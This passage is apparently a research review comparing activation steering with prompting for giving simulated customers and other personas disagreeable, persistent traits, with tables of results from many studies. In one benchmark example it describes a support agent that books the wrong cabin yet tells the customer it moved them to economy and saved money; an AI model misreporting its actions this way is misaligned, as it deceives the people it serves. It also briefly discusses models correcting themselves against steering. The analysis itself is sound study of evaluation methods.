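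"Resistance" can also suggest that the model is actively opposing the vector, which is a stronger claim than saying that a score rose only slightly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of active correction in another setting, where models were steered off topic while answering questions. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself and started again in 3.8% of cases while the steering was still on. Disabling 26 internal features associated with staying on topic reduced repeated attempts by a quarter. A model might correct an out-of-character insult in the same way, but these results concern the topic of a reply, and Feng and colleagues' scores don't show that Qwen did anything similar.

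Cadile's study comes closest to comparing models with and without safety training. Cadile tested Qwen and an "uncensored" Llama, which developers had trained to drop its safeguards. If those safeguards kept models empathetic, the uncensored model should have been easier to steer away from empathy. Steering Llama towards empathy worked in 94.4% of cases, but steering it away produced empty replies and repeated words. Qwen stayed coherent in both directions, with a success rate of 65.3%.

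This counts against the simple explanation that safety training blocks the unpleasant end of a trait, but the comparison is badly confounded because the models come from different families and the pushes differed greatly in relative size. At the layers that worked best for detection or steering, empathic and unempathic examples were about 12.3 units apart in Qwen and 1.0 in the uncensored Llama. The strongest push was 20 units in Qwen, 1.6 times that gap, and 10 units in Llama, ten times the gap. Such a large push could easily garble the text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Llama tolerated equally large pushes towards empathy.

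Further training can shift a tuned model's personality traits in either direction. *Persona Cartography* trained small sets of additional weights for the Big Five traits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, then strengthened or suppressed the traits by scaling or inverting those weights. Tuning therefore doesn't permanently fix a model's personality, though changing the weights may work where adding a single vector fails.

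The games may include a model without helpfulness tuning. Sun and Zhang call Qwen 2.5-7B a "base model", which usually means a model that has only been pretrained. If that is what they mean, helpfulness tuning can't explain why subtracting altruism worked badly. But this is weak evidence, because researchers also use the phrase loosely for whichever model they start from.

For a proper comparison, researchers would steer a pretrained model and its tuned version on the same questions, scaling each vector to the size of the model's activations. They would also try each model's vector in the other. If the pretrained model's self-interest vector moved the tuned model much further than the tuned model's own vector did, the tuned model would be capable of self-interest, and the problem would lie in the timid examples it wrote when researchers asked it to be selfish. If both vectors worked in the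 pretrained model and neither worked in the tuned one, the case that training makes the model resist steering would be much stronger.

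## In a single reply, does steering express the trait better than prompting?

When replies are equally coherent, a good prompt expresses a trait much more strongly than an ordinary trait vector, which is made by subtracting one average activation from another. Some researchers have closed this gap by training the vector to imitate a prompt, and others report that steering does better than prompting after a wider search for the right coefficient. A prompt and a vector together usually do better than either alone. Few of these experiments measured disagreeable traits separately, so the evidence for a blunt or stubborn character is mostly indirect.

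### Why coherence has to be equal

Raising the steering coefficient can make a trait unmistakable, but raising it too far makes the text incoherent. A simulated customer who writes "refund no refund unacceptable no" sounds angry but is useless for testing an agent. A judge that scores only anger would still rate this customer above one who writes a sharp, sensible complaint.

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, provide a real example. They made Llama 3.1 8B express emotions such as anger, fear and joy, and had GPT-4o check whether each open-ended reply showed the intended one. They also scored fluency and coherence from 1 to 5. The table shows some of their settings. (The coefficients for different vectors aren't comparable.)

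| Method | Replies showing the emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 77.5% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Instruction with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers, coefficient 5 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Vector at every layer, coefficient 0.55 | 72.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Same vector at every layer, coefficient 0.80 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

The last vector has the highest emotion score, but its replies barely make sense. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treat such cases as failures and keep only methods with an average fluency of at least 4. Among the settings in the table that meet this threshold, prompting is ahead by about 13 percentage points.

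The vector at two middle layers meets the minimum standard for coherence, but its replies are still less coherent than those from either prompt, so the comparison isn't equal. Lowering the vector's coefficient to match the prompts' coherence would probably also weaken the emotion, so the true gap may be wider than 13 points.

### Three small models at the same coherence

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared steering with prompting properly, by matching coherence. They measured how coherent each model's replies were when a prompt told it to show a trait, then searched for the steering coefficient that gave the same coherence and compared the trait scores.

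The search rarely finds a coefficient that matches the coherence of the prompted replies exactly, so they interpolate between the two nearest results. Suppose the prompted replies average 90 for coherence, one coefficient gives a coherence of 92 and a trait score of 40, and a larger one gives 84 and 60. Since 90 is a quarter of the way from 92 to 84, the estimated trait score is a quarter of the way from 40 to 60, or 45.

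Their coherence rubric lets the judge model give an incorrect answer a score of 100, and its example is something a mean person might say. A rude customer therefore shouldn't lose coherence points for rudeness.

The table shows trait scores out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). The steered models received no persona prompt. "Ordinary vector" means the subtraction method of Chen and colleagues, applied at one layer. "Improved method" means Heyman and Vandeputte's method.

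| Method | Coherence | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | its own | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary vector | same as prompt | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Ordinary vector | 80 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| Improved method | same as prompt | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Improved method | 80 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

At equal coherence, the ordinary vector scored less than a third as high as the prompt in the Llama models and about half as high in Qwen. All the steering scores rose when the coherence target was 80, which implies that the prompted replies had coherence above 80.

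On Qwen, whether the ordinary vector or the prompt scores higher depends on the coherence standard. At a coherence of 80, the vector appears to beat the prompt by 3 points, but at equal coherence it loses by 37.

The improved method's lead over prompting also varies by model. It is 12 points in Qwen but only about 1 point in each Llama model, which is essentially a tie. Prompting had left little room for improvement in the Llama models.

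Because the table averages the three traits, it gives only limited evidence about disagreeable characters. Evil is the closest of the three to antagonism, but sycophancy is roughly what a stubborn character needs to avoid. A method could score well on this average without expressing bluntness or skepticism well.

### Copying what a prompt does to activations

Heyman and Vandeputte improved steering by studying how a prompt changes a model's activations. They let the model write a reply with a trait prompt, then ran the same reply through the model again without that prompt. For token i, the prompt's effect at a given layer is

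Δᵢ = hᵢ(with prompt) − hᵢ(without prompt)

The words of the reply are identical in both runs, so the difference comes from the prompt. An ordinary trait vector adds the same amount at every token, but the prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. For sycophancy, the effect was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have become more or less flattering.

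This makes sense for a character too. An impatient customer's manner depends heavily on whether the next sentence begins "Thanks" or "So where", and very little on the middle digits of an order number, where strong steering can only do damage.

The improved method therefore lets the strength vary:

h' = h + αλ(h)z

Here z is the trait direction, α is the overall coefficient, and λ(h) is a strength calculated from the current activation:

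λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The vector w and the number b are learned in training. If w · h + b is 2 at the start of a sentence, steering adds 2αz to the activation there. If it is −1 in the middle of an order number, λ is zero and the activation doesn't change.

In the strongest version, every layer has its own z, w and b. Training adjusts them together to minimize the average squared difference between the steered and prompted activations. The researchers discard prompted replies that fail to show the trait or lack coherence, so training uses only the prompt's successes. They suggest that this filter could allow steering to surpass prompting. That may help explain the large gain in Qwen, where prompting was weakest.

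The varying strength probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, judging by the scores for other versions. All four versions below were trained to match the prompted activations, and their scores are again taken at the same coherence as the prompted replies.

| Where the model is steered | Strength | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | constant | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
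| One layer | varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer | constant | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer | varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Varying the steering strength helps considerably when the researchers steer only one layer. When they steer every layer, varying it raises the score by 5 points in one model, makes no difference in another, and lowers the score by 3 points in the third. Most of the gain comes from training the vectors and applying them at every layer.

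This doesn't justify adding ordinary vectors at every layer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried that with vectors trained separately as classifiers, but got the best balance of emotion and text quality by steering only a few middle layers. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all layers jointly, so each vector could be adjusted for the effects of the earlier ones.

Steering with a constant vector may work as well as it does because the model's later layers partly correct it. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a constant sycophancy vector at one layer moved that layer's activations further from those produced by prompting. In later layers, the activations moved closer to the prompted ones, and their pattern across tokens came to resemble the pattern under prompting.

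Steering imitated the prompted activations very closely. From layer 10 onwards, steering every layer produced activations closer to the prompted ones than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did. This result is again for sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, though Heyman and Vandeputte report similar trends elsewhere.

They also tested the method on AxBench, a benchmark where a model must work a given concept into its answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and is the harmonic mean of ratings for the concept, fluency and relevance, so a very low rating on any of them lowers the score sharply. Over 500 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, an ordinary vector scored 0.32, prompting 1.08 and the improved method 1.12. In the 2B version, the improved method scored 0.87 and prompting 0.73, but the improved method's answers were noticeably less relevant to the question.

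The method learns from prompted replies, which is a drawback for a disagreeable persona. If a model told to be stubborn gives way in most replies, few examples will pass the filter, and those may be mild. The method is also less convenient than computing an ordinary steering vector by subtraction, because it requires training.

### Steering towards low agreeableness

Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, report that even a simple subtracted vector can beat prompting if researchers search widely enough for the right setting. Banayeeanzade and colleagues, who included Blas and Ferrara, had reached the opposite conclusion.

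They made each vector from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing a Big Five trait and half its opposite. One statement for agreeableness was "I like to see the best in others." The model being steered only reads the statements, presented as its own answers to "Tell me about yourself." Like the handwritten replies for impatient customers, these statements can describe a disposition that the model would rarely express when prompted.

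The vector is half the difference between the two averages:

v = ½ [mean(trait) − mean(opposite)]

One unit of steering therefore moves an activation half the distance between the averages, regardless of how large activations usually are at that layer. Blas and colleagues raised the coefficient one unit at a time at each layer, with no upper limit, until fluency fell too far or the replies began repeating.

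They tested the models on invented situations that ended with a question such as "What would you do?" Each reply began "I would" and could run to 64 tokens. GPT-5.1 then scored the trait from 1 to 5. The researchers steered towards both ends of each Big Five dimension and combined the results as

Φ = average over five traits of (high + 6 − low)

where "high" is the score when steering towards a trait and "low" is the score when steering away from it. The maximum is 10. A method with no effect would give equal scores in both directions, so it would get 6, not 0.

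| Model | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5 | 9.0 |

Steering with a vector expressed the trait better than prompting in 11 of 14 models. Blas and colleagues put the advantage at 3.6% to 16.4%, but they calculated those percentages from a score of zero rather than from the no-effect level. In Olmo 3.1 32B, which had the largest gain, the prompt raised the score 1.3 points above the no-effect level and the vector raised it 2.5 points. The three exceptions were all Gemma 3 models, including a 1B version in which the vectors hardly worked.

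Steering away from agreeableness lowered its score substantially. On the same scale from 1 to 5, the best results from the search were 1.0 to 1.3 in the five Qwen3 models, 1.1 to 1.5 in three Llama models, 1.2 and 1.7 in two Olmo models, and 1.6 to 2.0 in three Gemma models.

The scores are much higher than those of Feng and colleagues, who raised self-interest in Qwen2.5-7B to only 20.8 out of 100. Blas and colleagues searched a wider range of coefficients, which may explain part of the difference. Their best coefficient for conscientiousness in Qwen3-1.7B was 9. Their unit is half the difference between averages, so this is 4.5 times the full difference, while Feng and colleagues stopped at 2 times. The questions may also matter, since Blas and colleagues asked what the model itself would do.

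However, a classifier rather than GPT-5.1 produced the agreeableness scores in the search. Blas and colleagues trained it on the same statements they used to make the vector, and it scored each reply without the question. A model that just echoed the disagreeable statements could get an excellent score, which is why they used the classifier only to choose settings. Φ averages all five traits, so a vector could do better than the prompt overall but worse on low agreeableness.

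In Feng and colleagues' PersonalityBench comparison, steering and prompting both scored 4.75 for antagonism, even though the prompt contained only a single adjective. This result doesn't fit their remark that the trait is hard to elicit by prompting. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room to tell the methods apart, so the tie doesn't show that they are equally good.

### Why the results disagree

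Prompt quality accounts for part of the disagreement. Adding examples to an instruction raised the emotion score in Llama 3.1 8B by 10 points. Blas and colleagues instead gave each model a fixed paragraph from earlier work, with no sample replies. The one for low agreeableness begins "You are a person of distrust, immorality, selfishness, competition, arrogance, and apathy." A better prompt might reverse some of the closer results, such as the one for Llama 3.2 3B, where the vector led by only 0.3 points.

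The tuning of the vector matters at least as much. Among the emotion vectors that Banayeeanzade and colleagues list as representative, those with acceptable fluency produced the right emotion in 50% to 75% of replies, depending on the source text, layers and coefficient. The weakest prompt they list also scored 75%, so comparing it with the best vector would show no difference, while comparing the best prompt with the weakest vector would show a 37-point gap.

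Blas and colleagues blame earlier negative results on searches that covered too few coefficients or used units that weren't comparable across layers. That criticism is reasonable, but their comparison is biased in favor of steering. They chose the best layer and coefficient for each trait and direction, apparently on the same questions they used for the final comparison, and did no comparable search for the prompt. Picking the best of many settings tends to overstate how well that setting works. Rescoring the replies with GPT-5.1 removes some of this advantage, but not the part that comes from reusing the questions.

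They also didn't match coherence. Their fluency test uses a classifier trained to recognize acceptable English sentences, so a grammatical reply that misses the point can pass. A model also has little room to become incoherent in short replies that begin "I would". Since a looser coherence standard was enough to reverse the result in Qwen2.5 7B, unmatched coherence could account for some of the vector's wins.

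Steering works better for some behaviours than others. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting was often better than steering at producing particular formats, such as answers without commas. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting produced the right format 86% of the time, compared with 72% for their best steering method. They also found that a single direction per layer couldn't reproduce the effect of some of these prompts. A model's manner is probably easier to steer than the format of its answers. This fits Bas and Novak's finding, across 50 behaviours, that steering is better at shifting dispositions than at supplying knowledge.

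Steering may have more room to improve on prompting for low agreeableness, since the trait was often hard to recognize in Bhandari and colleagues' prompted debates. Vectors made from written examples are more likely to outperform prompting than vectors made from prompted replies are.

Whether steering or prompting does better can also depend on how the trait is scored. When asked to choose its current emotion from a list, a prompted Llama 3.1 8B picked the intended one every time. One steering vector influenced 73% of the model's open-ended replies but changed its choice from the list only 2% of the time. By contrast, the Big Five probing study, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found clearer steering effects on fixed choices than on free text. Neither format consistently favours steering, so tests of a simulated customer should use conversation, since that is how the customer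 will be used.

A general agreeableness score may also favor the wrong character. The rubric that Blas and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 describes agreeableness as trust, morality, altruism, cooperation, modesty and sympathy. A swindler who cheerfully accepts a voucher could score lower than an honest customer who politely insists on a refund. The method with the more extreme score could easily be the worse one for this customer.

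Nearly all these comparisons give the highest score to the strongest expression of a trait, but a tester may want a customer who is only mildly impatient. Vectors seem better suited to this. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that words such as "slightly" and "intensely" do change how strong an emotion sounds, but that prompts offer less control over intensity than vectors. Blas and colleagues measured how steered traits changed as the coefficient rose to its best value, and for 89% of these trends a straight line explained at least 85% of the variation. Doubling a modest coefficient should therefore roughly double the change in the trait.

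Steering controls the character's other traits less precisely. In 10 of 13 models, agreeableness and conscientiousness tended to rise and fall together. Making a customer less agreeable could therefore also make them less careful, so the tester should check other traits as well as the target.

### Using a prompt and a vector together

A simulated customer needs a written persona anyway, so it is often more useful to compare a prompt alone with the same prompt plus a vector. Blas and colleagues found that the combination beat either method alone in 13 of 14 models. In Gemma 3 27B, the combined score inferred from the published percentages is 9.5, compared with 7.5 for the vector and 9.0 for the prompt. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the inferred score is 8.9, compared with 8.5 for the vector and 7.3 for the prompt.

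The Gemma result shows that adding a vector to a strong prompt can work better than the prompt alone, even when the vector alone works less well than the prompt. A tester who tries steering only without a prompt could therefore reject a vector that would have helped.

Heyman and Vandeputte saw a similar benefit with format instructions. Adding their single-layer method to a prompt raised the success rate by 7 to 24 points in all four models they tested. Coherence fell by up to 6 points, so some of the gain may have come from steering strongly enough to make the text less coherent.

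The Big Five probing study seems to contradict these results. It asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose the five statements that best fitted its personality from a list of five extraverted ones (such as "I am the life of the party") and five introverted ones (such as "I don't talk a lot"). When the prompt had no character description, steering moved the model's choices from one set to the other. When the prompt described an extraverted character, the model kept choosing the extraverted statements at every steering coefficient.

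That experiment was an unusually hard test for the vector. Steering towards introversion contradicted the written character, and steering towards extraversion could add nothing to answers that were already extraverted. The researchers also added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, whereas Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply. The result shows that a written character can override an opposing vector added at one token, but it leaves open whether a vector helps when it supports the character and is added throughout the reply.

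A vector's effect can also depend on which character the model is playing. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, the same vector made an evil character more evil but left the default assistant's evilness rating unchanged.

If trait vectors behave the same way, the written persona is essential, because steering could strengthen the pleasant assistant if that persona fades. A vector for a specific trait, such as impatience, may not carry this risk, since it is meant to represent that trait rather than whatever the current character prefers.

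The best coefficient may also change when a prompt is present, because the prompt has already moved the activations and a coefficient that suited the model without a prompt could be too strong. Blas and colleagues combined the prompt with the settings they had chosen for the vector alone, so the combination might do even better with its own settings. A tester should choose the coefficient with the full persona and order history in place, then compare the prompt, the vector and the combination at the same level of coherence.

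## Over a long conversation, does steering hold the trait better than prompting?

Steering may hold a disagreeable trait better than prompting does, but the evidence is limited. In the one direct comparison, annotators saw the trait fade in 23% of steered conversations and 94% of prompted ones. Those conversations lasted only ten turns, and each method was tested on a different model. When the same researchers steered another model, the trait faded in most conversations.

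### What a constant push can do

Steering may hold the trait better than prompting, mainly because it adds the same vector to the model's activations at every token, while a persona prompt becomes a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows.

However, the vector is not the only influence on the next reply. A steered model still reads the agent's apologies and offers, along with any concessions it has already made itself. A simple model shows how these influences could combine. Let xₜ be the strength of the trait in turn t, and suppose that

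xₜ = k·xₜ₋₁ + pₜ + s − cₜ

Here k is the share of the previous turn's manner that carries over, because the model tends to continue in the style of its own text. The prompt adds pₜ, the vector adds a constant s, and the partner's friendliness subtracts cₜ. The table uses invented numbers, with k = 0.5 and no trait before the first turn.

| Situation | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
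| Vector only (s = 2) | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 |
| Prompt only, losing influence (p = 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5) | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.63 |
| Vector (s = 2) with an increasingly kind partner (c = 0, 1, 2, 3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |

With the vector alone, the trait grows even though the steering strength stays constant, because each disagreeable reply makes another more likely. The trait disappears if the conversation partner becomes kind enough, even with the vector still on. Under constant steering, the trait can therefore grow, hold steady or disappear, and only experiments can show which outcome is most common.

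### Ten turns with a difficult customer

He and colleagues made vectors for impatience, skepticism, confusion and incoherence from handwritten replies, and call their method TraitBasis. To test it, they combined 20 situations with the four traits and three intensities, for a total of 240 ten-turn conversations per method. At the lowest intensity, the customer was neutral.

They compared steering with prompting and two forms of fine-tuning (further training on examples). For prompting, another model wrote a system prompt for each trait, intensity and situation. Full fine-tuning used about 13,000 examples, mostly from real customer-support conversations. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, used about 3,000 examples per trait.

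To measure persistence, He and colleagues took the customer's first four and last four messages and shuffled the order of the two sets. Three annotators and a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then assessed whether the trait had faded, stayed equally strong or escalated.

| Method | Faded | Stayed the same | Escalated | Faded, according to the judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 22.9% | 24.8% | 52.4% | 33.2% |
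| Full fine-tuning | 65.7% | 5.0% | 29.4% | 56.6% |
| LoRA | 86.0% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 58.0% |
| Prompt | 94.3% | 1.3% | 4.4% | 84.5% |

Steering held steady in more conversations than prompting did, by 23.5 percentage points. Still, only a quarter of the steered conversations held steady, and more than half escalated. The paper's main claim about stability, that steering leads by 19.8%, refers to its lead over full fine-tuning on the same measure, also in percentage points.

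A better measure for a customer who must not soften is the share of conversations in which the trait held or grew. That share was 77% for steering, 34% for full fine-tuning, 14% for LoRA and 6% for prompting. The judge model rated traits as much less steady than the annotators did, which cut the 19.8-point lead to 4 points, but steered traits still faded least often in its ratings.

Steering had the highest share of steady conversations for all four traits. Skepticism was especially hard to maintain with the other methods. It faded in 96.4% of conversations with prompting, 95.7% with LoRA and 67.9% with full fine-tuning. With steering, it escalated in 63.6% of conversations.

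He and colleagues describe the escalation as realistic. That is plausible for someone who has waited two weeks for a parcel and still has no solution, but the annotators judged only which part showed the trait more strongly. They sometimes saw the customer's messages without the agent's replies, so they couldn't always tell whether a customer had calmed down because the agent had fixed the problem.

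The ratings also record the direction of a change but not its size. A customer who goes from furious to irritated counts as fading, just like one who ends up thanking the agent. A method that produces a stronger trait at the start also leaves more room for the trait to fade.

It's also unclear how many conversations the percentages cover. A third of the 240 customers were neutral and had no trait to lose. The published 96.4% for skepticism doesn't match a whole number of conversations out of 60, or out of the 40 that remain without the neutral customers, which suggests that the researchers left some conversations out.

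### Was it the vector or the model?

A more serious problem is that GPT-4.1 wrote the prompted customers' messages, while the steered and fine-tuned customers ran on Llama 3.1 8B. Comparing steering with prompting in this study therefore also means comparing Llama with GPT-4.1.

The mismatch between models matters because Reani and colleagues found that some models soften much faster than others, and GPT-4.1 might be one that softens quickly. The mismatch could also have put steering at a disadvantage, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models kept their characters better, and Llama 3.1 8B is small.

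He and colleagues justify using Llama by showing that, without steering, it is comparable to GPT-4o as a simulated customer. GPT-4o, acting as the agent, completed 55.0% of shopping tasks when Llama played the customer and 60.4% when GPT-4o played both roles. But this comparison measures how often the agent succeeds, not whether the customer becomes less disagreeable over the conversation, and it doesn't cover GPT-4.1.

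The fine-tuned customers provide a fairer comparison because they also ran on Llama 3.1 8B and had a system prompt describing how to behave. The trait faded about three times as often with full fine-tuning as with steering. The training data could explain some of this difference. Real customers often calm down once someone helps them, so a model trained on their messages may learn to calm down too.

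The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, comparing steering only with full fine-tuning. The trait faded in 62.6% of steered conversations and 72.6% of fine-tuned ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the method works across model families, but steering's lead shrank from 43 percentage points to 10, and most steered customers now softened.

The vectors may have been weaker in Qwen, where raters correctly picked the high-intensity conversation over the neutral one 73.75% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Llama. Whatever the reason, adding a vector at every token did not reliably prevent softening. Without a prompted version of Qwen, we also can't tell whether steering beat prompting in that model.

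Prompting did well on the traits most relevant here in a test with shorter conversations. He et al. gave customers two traits at once for five turns and asked annotators to name them. Steering produced more correct pairs overall (62.5% against 37.9% for prompting), mainly because annotators rarely recognized incoherence when it was prompted. When the pair was impatience and skepticism, annotators recognized impatience in 97.5% of prompted conversations and 80% of steered ones, and skepticism in 85% and 80%. Prompting may therefore produce these traits well but have trouble maintaining them.

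Steering could also help a trait last by changing how the conversation partner responds. A customer who withholds an order number makes the problem harder for the agent to solve, so the customer still has something to complain about in the tenth turn. This would be useful in a simulation, but it isn't the same as staying firm when a helpful agent offers a compromise.

One published conversation from τ-Trait, an extension of τ-Bench with steered customers, shows this kind of resistance. The instruction describes an angry but cooperative customer who wants to downgrade business-class flights to economy. Without steering, the customer approves the agent's plan and ends by calling the agent "really helpful". With the skepticism vector, the customer asks why they should bother giving any details, then grudgingly supplies a user ID.

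The agent eventually requests business class again, but reports that it has moved the customer to economy and saved them $6,594. The customer, who couldn't see the mistake, ends the conversation without another word. A thoroughly skeptical customer might have asked for proof. The example shows a customer who resists giving information, but it doesn't show skepticism that lasts until the end.

Across the benchmark, the effect of these customers depended heavily on the agent. With customers steered to be impatient, GPT-5's success rate on shopping tasks fell by 62.6%, while GLM-4.5's fell by 2.6%. These drops are relative to ordinary customers, so they don't show that steering made the tests harder than prompting for impatience would have. In ECom-Bench, prompting alone also produced a noticeable drop.

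The paper's contact address is at Collinear AI, which also hosts the benchmark's code. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted the paper for its 2026 conference, but the company's involvement is another reason to want an independent replication, ideally one that tests prompting and steering on the same model.

### Choosing the strength at every turn

A fixed coefficient applies the same push whether the agent has just apologized or just lost the order. Feng and colleagues developed a system called PERSONA-FLOW that chooses new coefficients for every reply. Before answering, the model reads its character description and the latest message, then predicts an adjustment from −2 to +2 for each Big Five dimension. The system ignores adjustments of 0.5 or less in either direction and adds up the rest:

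v = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the vector for dimension i and αᵢ is its predicted coefficient. Suppose the model predicts −1.5 for agreeableness, +1 for neuroticism and +0.3 for extraversion. The system subtracts 1.5 times the agreeableness vector, adds the neuroticism vector and does not steer extraversion. It then generates the reply with the combined vector applied.

To test the system, Feng and colleagues built PERSONA-EVOLVE, a benchmark of 100 sessions with eight scenarios each. Each session follows one character through a series of events and changing emotions. In one scenario, an overwhelmed food-truck owner gets an invitation to weekly meetups while customers queue outside. The unsteered model thanks the organizer and says joining sounds great but mentions being short of time. The steered model begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and says it can't commit.

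Steered replies won up to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model and measure. The measures were how well a reply showed the expected traits, how well it fitted the role and how authentic it sounded. In the food-truck example, the unsteered model names the owner's business, so it apparently had the character description too. A win therefore shows that steering improved on at least a basic persona prompt in that situation.

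A win rate over all 800 scenarios doesn't show that a trait lasted, because it doesn't compare the first scenario in a session with the eighth. A steered character could soften throughout a session and still win every comparison because the unsteered one softened more. The benchmark also rewards suitable emotional changes, so a character who was equally irritable in all eight scenarios would often be judged wrong.

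The steered model also gets an extra step to plan how the character should react. An unsteered model might also improve if it wrote down "be less agreeable and more anxious" before each reply. Comparing the two would separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of the vector.

Predicting the steering coefficients turn by turn is especially risky for a stubborn character, because the model choosing them has itself been tuned for helpfulness. After a friendly apology, it might choose coefficients that make the customer more agreeable, and the steering would then speed up the softening. A tester could prevent this by setting a minimum strength for the disagreeable vector and letting the model adjust only the other traits.

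*Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule, which steers a model more strongly when it starts to leave its role. The paper studies teams of models that write software together, each with its own job. A code reviewer leaves its role, for example, when it rewrites the code instead of commenting on it.

For each role, they make a vector by comparing the model's activations with and without the role instruction. They also train a detector, a simple classifier that reads an activation h and estimates the probability p that the model is overstepping:

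p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w and the number b come from training, and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At each token, the model's activation becomes

h' = h + αpv

With α = 2, the steering adds 0.2v when the estimated probability that the model is leaving its role is 0.1, and 1.8v when it is 0.9. The method for imitating prompts in *Steer Like the LLM* also varies the strength by token, but it is trained to find where a prompt has the most influence rather than where the model is leaving its role.

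The table shows the percentage of software tasks in which at least one member overstepped. Each column uses the same model throughout, unlike in the comparison of simulated customers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B in ChatDev | Llama 3.1 8B in MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction only | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Instruction with examples | 25.9% | 18.8% |
| Judge checks and regenerates replies | 15.3% | 15.3% |
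| LoRA | 11.5% | 19.3% |
| Role instruction with adjustable steering | 7.8% | 7.8% |

(ChatDev and MetaGPT are systems that organize models into software teams.)

This is better evidence than TraitBasis that steering can add something to a prompt, even one with examples. A single lapse by any member counts against the whole task, so the score also depends on members keeping to their roles throughout. But Yang and colleagues did not report whether lapses became more common later in a task. Reviewing code is also a set of duties rather than a disposition, so a model can do it and still be friendly to everyone.

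The same approach could work for a stubborn customer. A tester would train the detector to distinguish conceding replies from firm ones, then add a stubbornness vector whenever a concession looked likely. The tester would have to label justified concessions as acceptable, or the steering would push the customer to keep arguing after the agent had paid the full refund. Yang and colleagues trained their detector on finished work but used it while the model was still writing, so the tester would also need to test a concession detector on unfinished replies.

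### Steering in groups of models

The longest steered interactions come from Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They put three copies of a model into a conversation without a topic, roles or goals. The copies kept introducing new words, but the meaning of their messages soon stopped moving further from its starting point.

One possible cause was sycophancy, since models that accommodate one another might end up saying similar things. Kong and colleagues tested this by steering against sycophancy. This was one of 13 types of intervention, which also included alternative prompts and personas. They ran most conditions three times, for 200 rounds each. They converted the text of each ten-round block into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far each block had moved from the first. They also compared separate runs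 with one another.

None of the 13 interventions reliably restored a wider range of meaning. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate runs differ more, but only because each run produced its own repetitive and often nonsensical text. Neither steering nor different prompts solved the problem, so the study gives no reason to prefer either.

It also doesn't show that steering failed to reduce sycophancy, because the models may have disagreed more while staying on the same subject. Two people who argue about the same refund for 200 rounds cover a narrow range of meaning without agreeing on anything. With three runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

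A single model continuing from its own text, with no partner, showed the same early movement followed by a slowdown. Kong and colleagues suggest that the model's earlier text reinforces whatever already dominates it. If a similar process affects manner, a steered customer's first few replies may matter a great deal, because whichever manner it starts with, firm or polite, could become harder to change.

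Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) also steered simulated people used in social science, in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a choice between a safe payment and a gamble, an offer to accept or reject in the Ultimatum Game, and two creative tasks. They compared prompting with two kinds of steering. Probe steering relies on a trained classifier, while the other method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment.

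Both kinds of steering generally had more effect than a basic persona prompt. The advantage narrowed when the prompt included six examples or asked the model to reason step by step, which fits the earlier evidence that prompt quality affects the outcome. These results come from separate decisions and creative answers, so they don't show how a steered persona behaves after a long conversation.

The Ultimatum Game could be adapted to test persistence. Fan and colleagues varied the offer from 10 to 100 tokens out of 100. A researcher could repeat these offers during a long, friendly conversation and record the smallest one the model accepts each time. If a stubborn negotiator first refuses anything below 50 but later accepts 20, it has softened, even if its tone is still gruff.

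### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to compare a low-agreeableness vector with a strong prompt over dozens of turns. TraitBasis comes closest in its choice of traits, but it covers ten turns and uses different models. Reani and colleagues followed unpleasant characters for 100 turns without steering them, and Kong and colleagues steered models for 200 rounds without measuring whether they gave way.

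A suitable experiment would use one open-weight model that softens noticeably when prompted, since a model that already holds its character leaves nothing to improve. The model would play the same customer for at least 60 turns under five conditions:

- a detailed persona prompt with sample replies and an instruction not to give way to friendliness;
- the same prompt, repeated every few turns;
- the same prompt with a low-agreeableness vector;
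- the same prompt with a random vector of equal length;
- the vector with a prompt that gives only the facts of the complaint.

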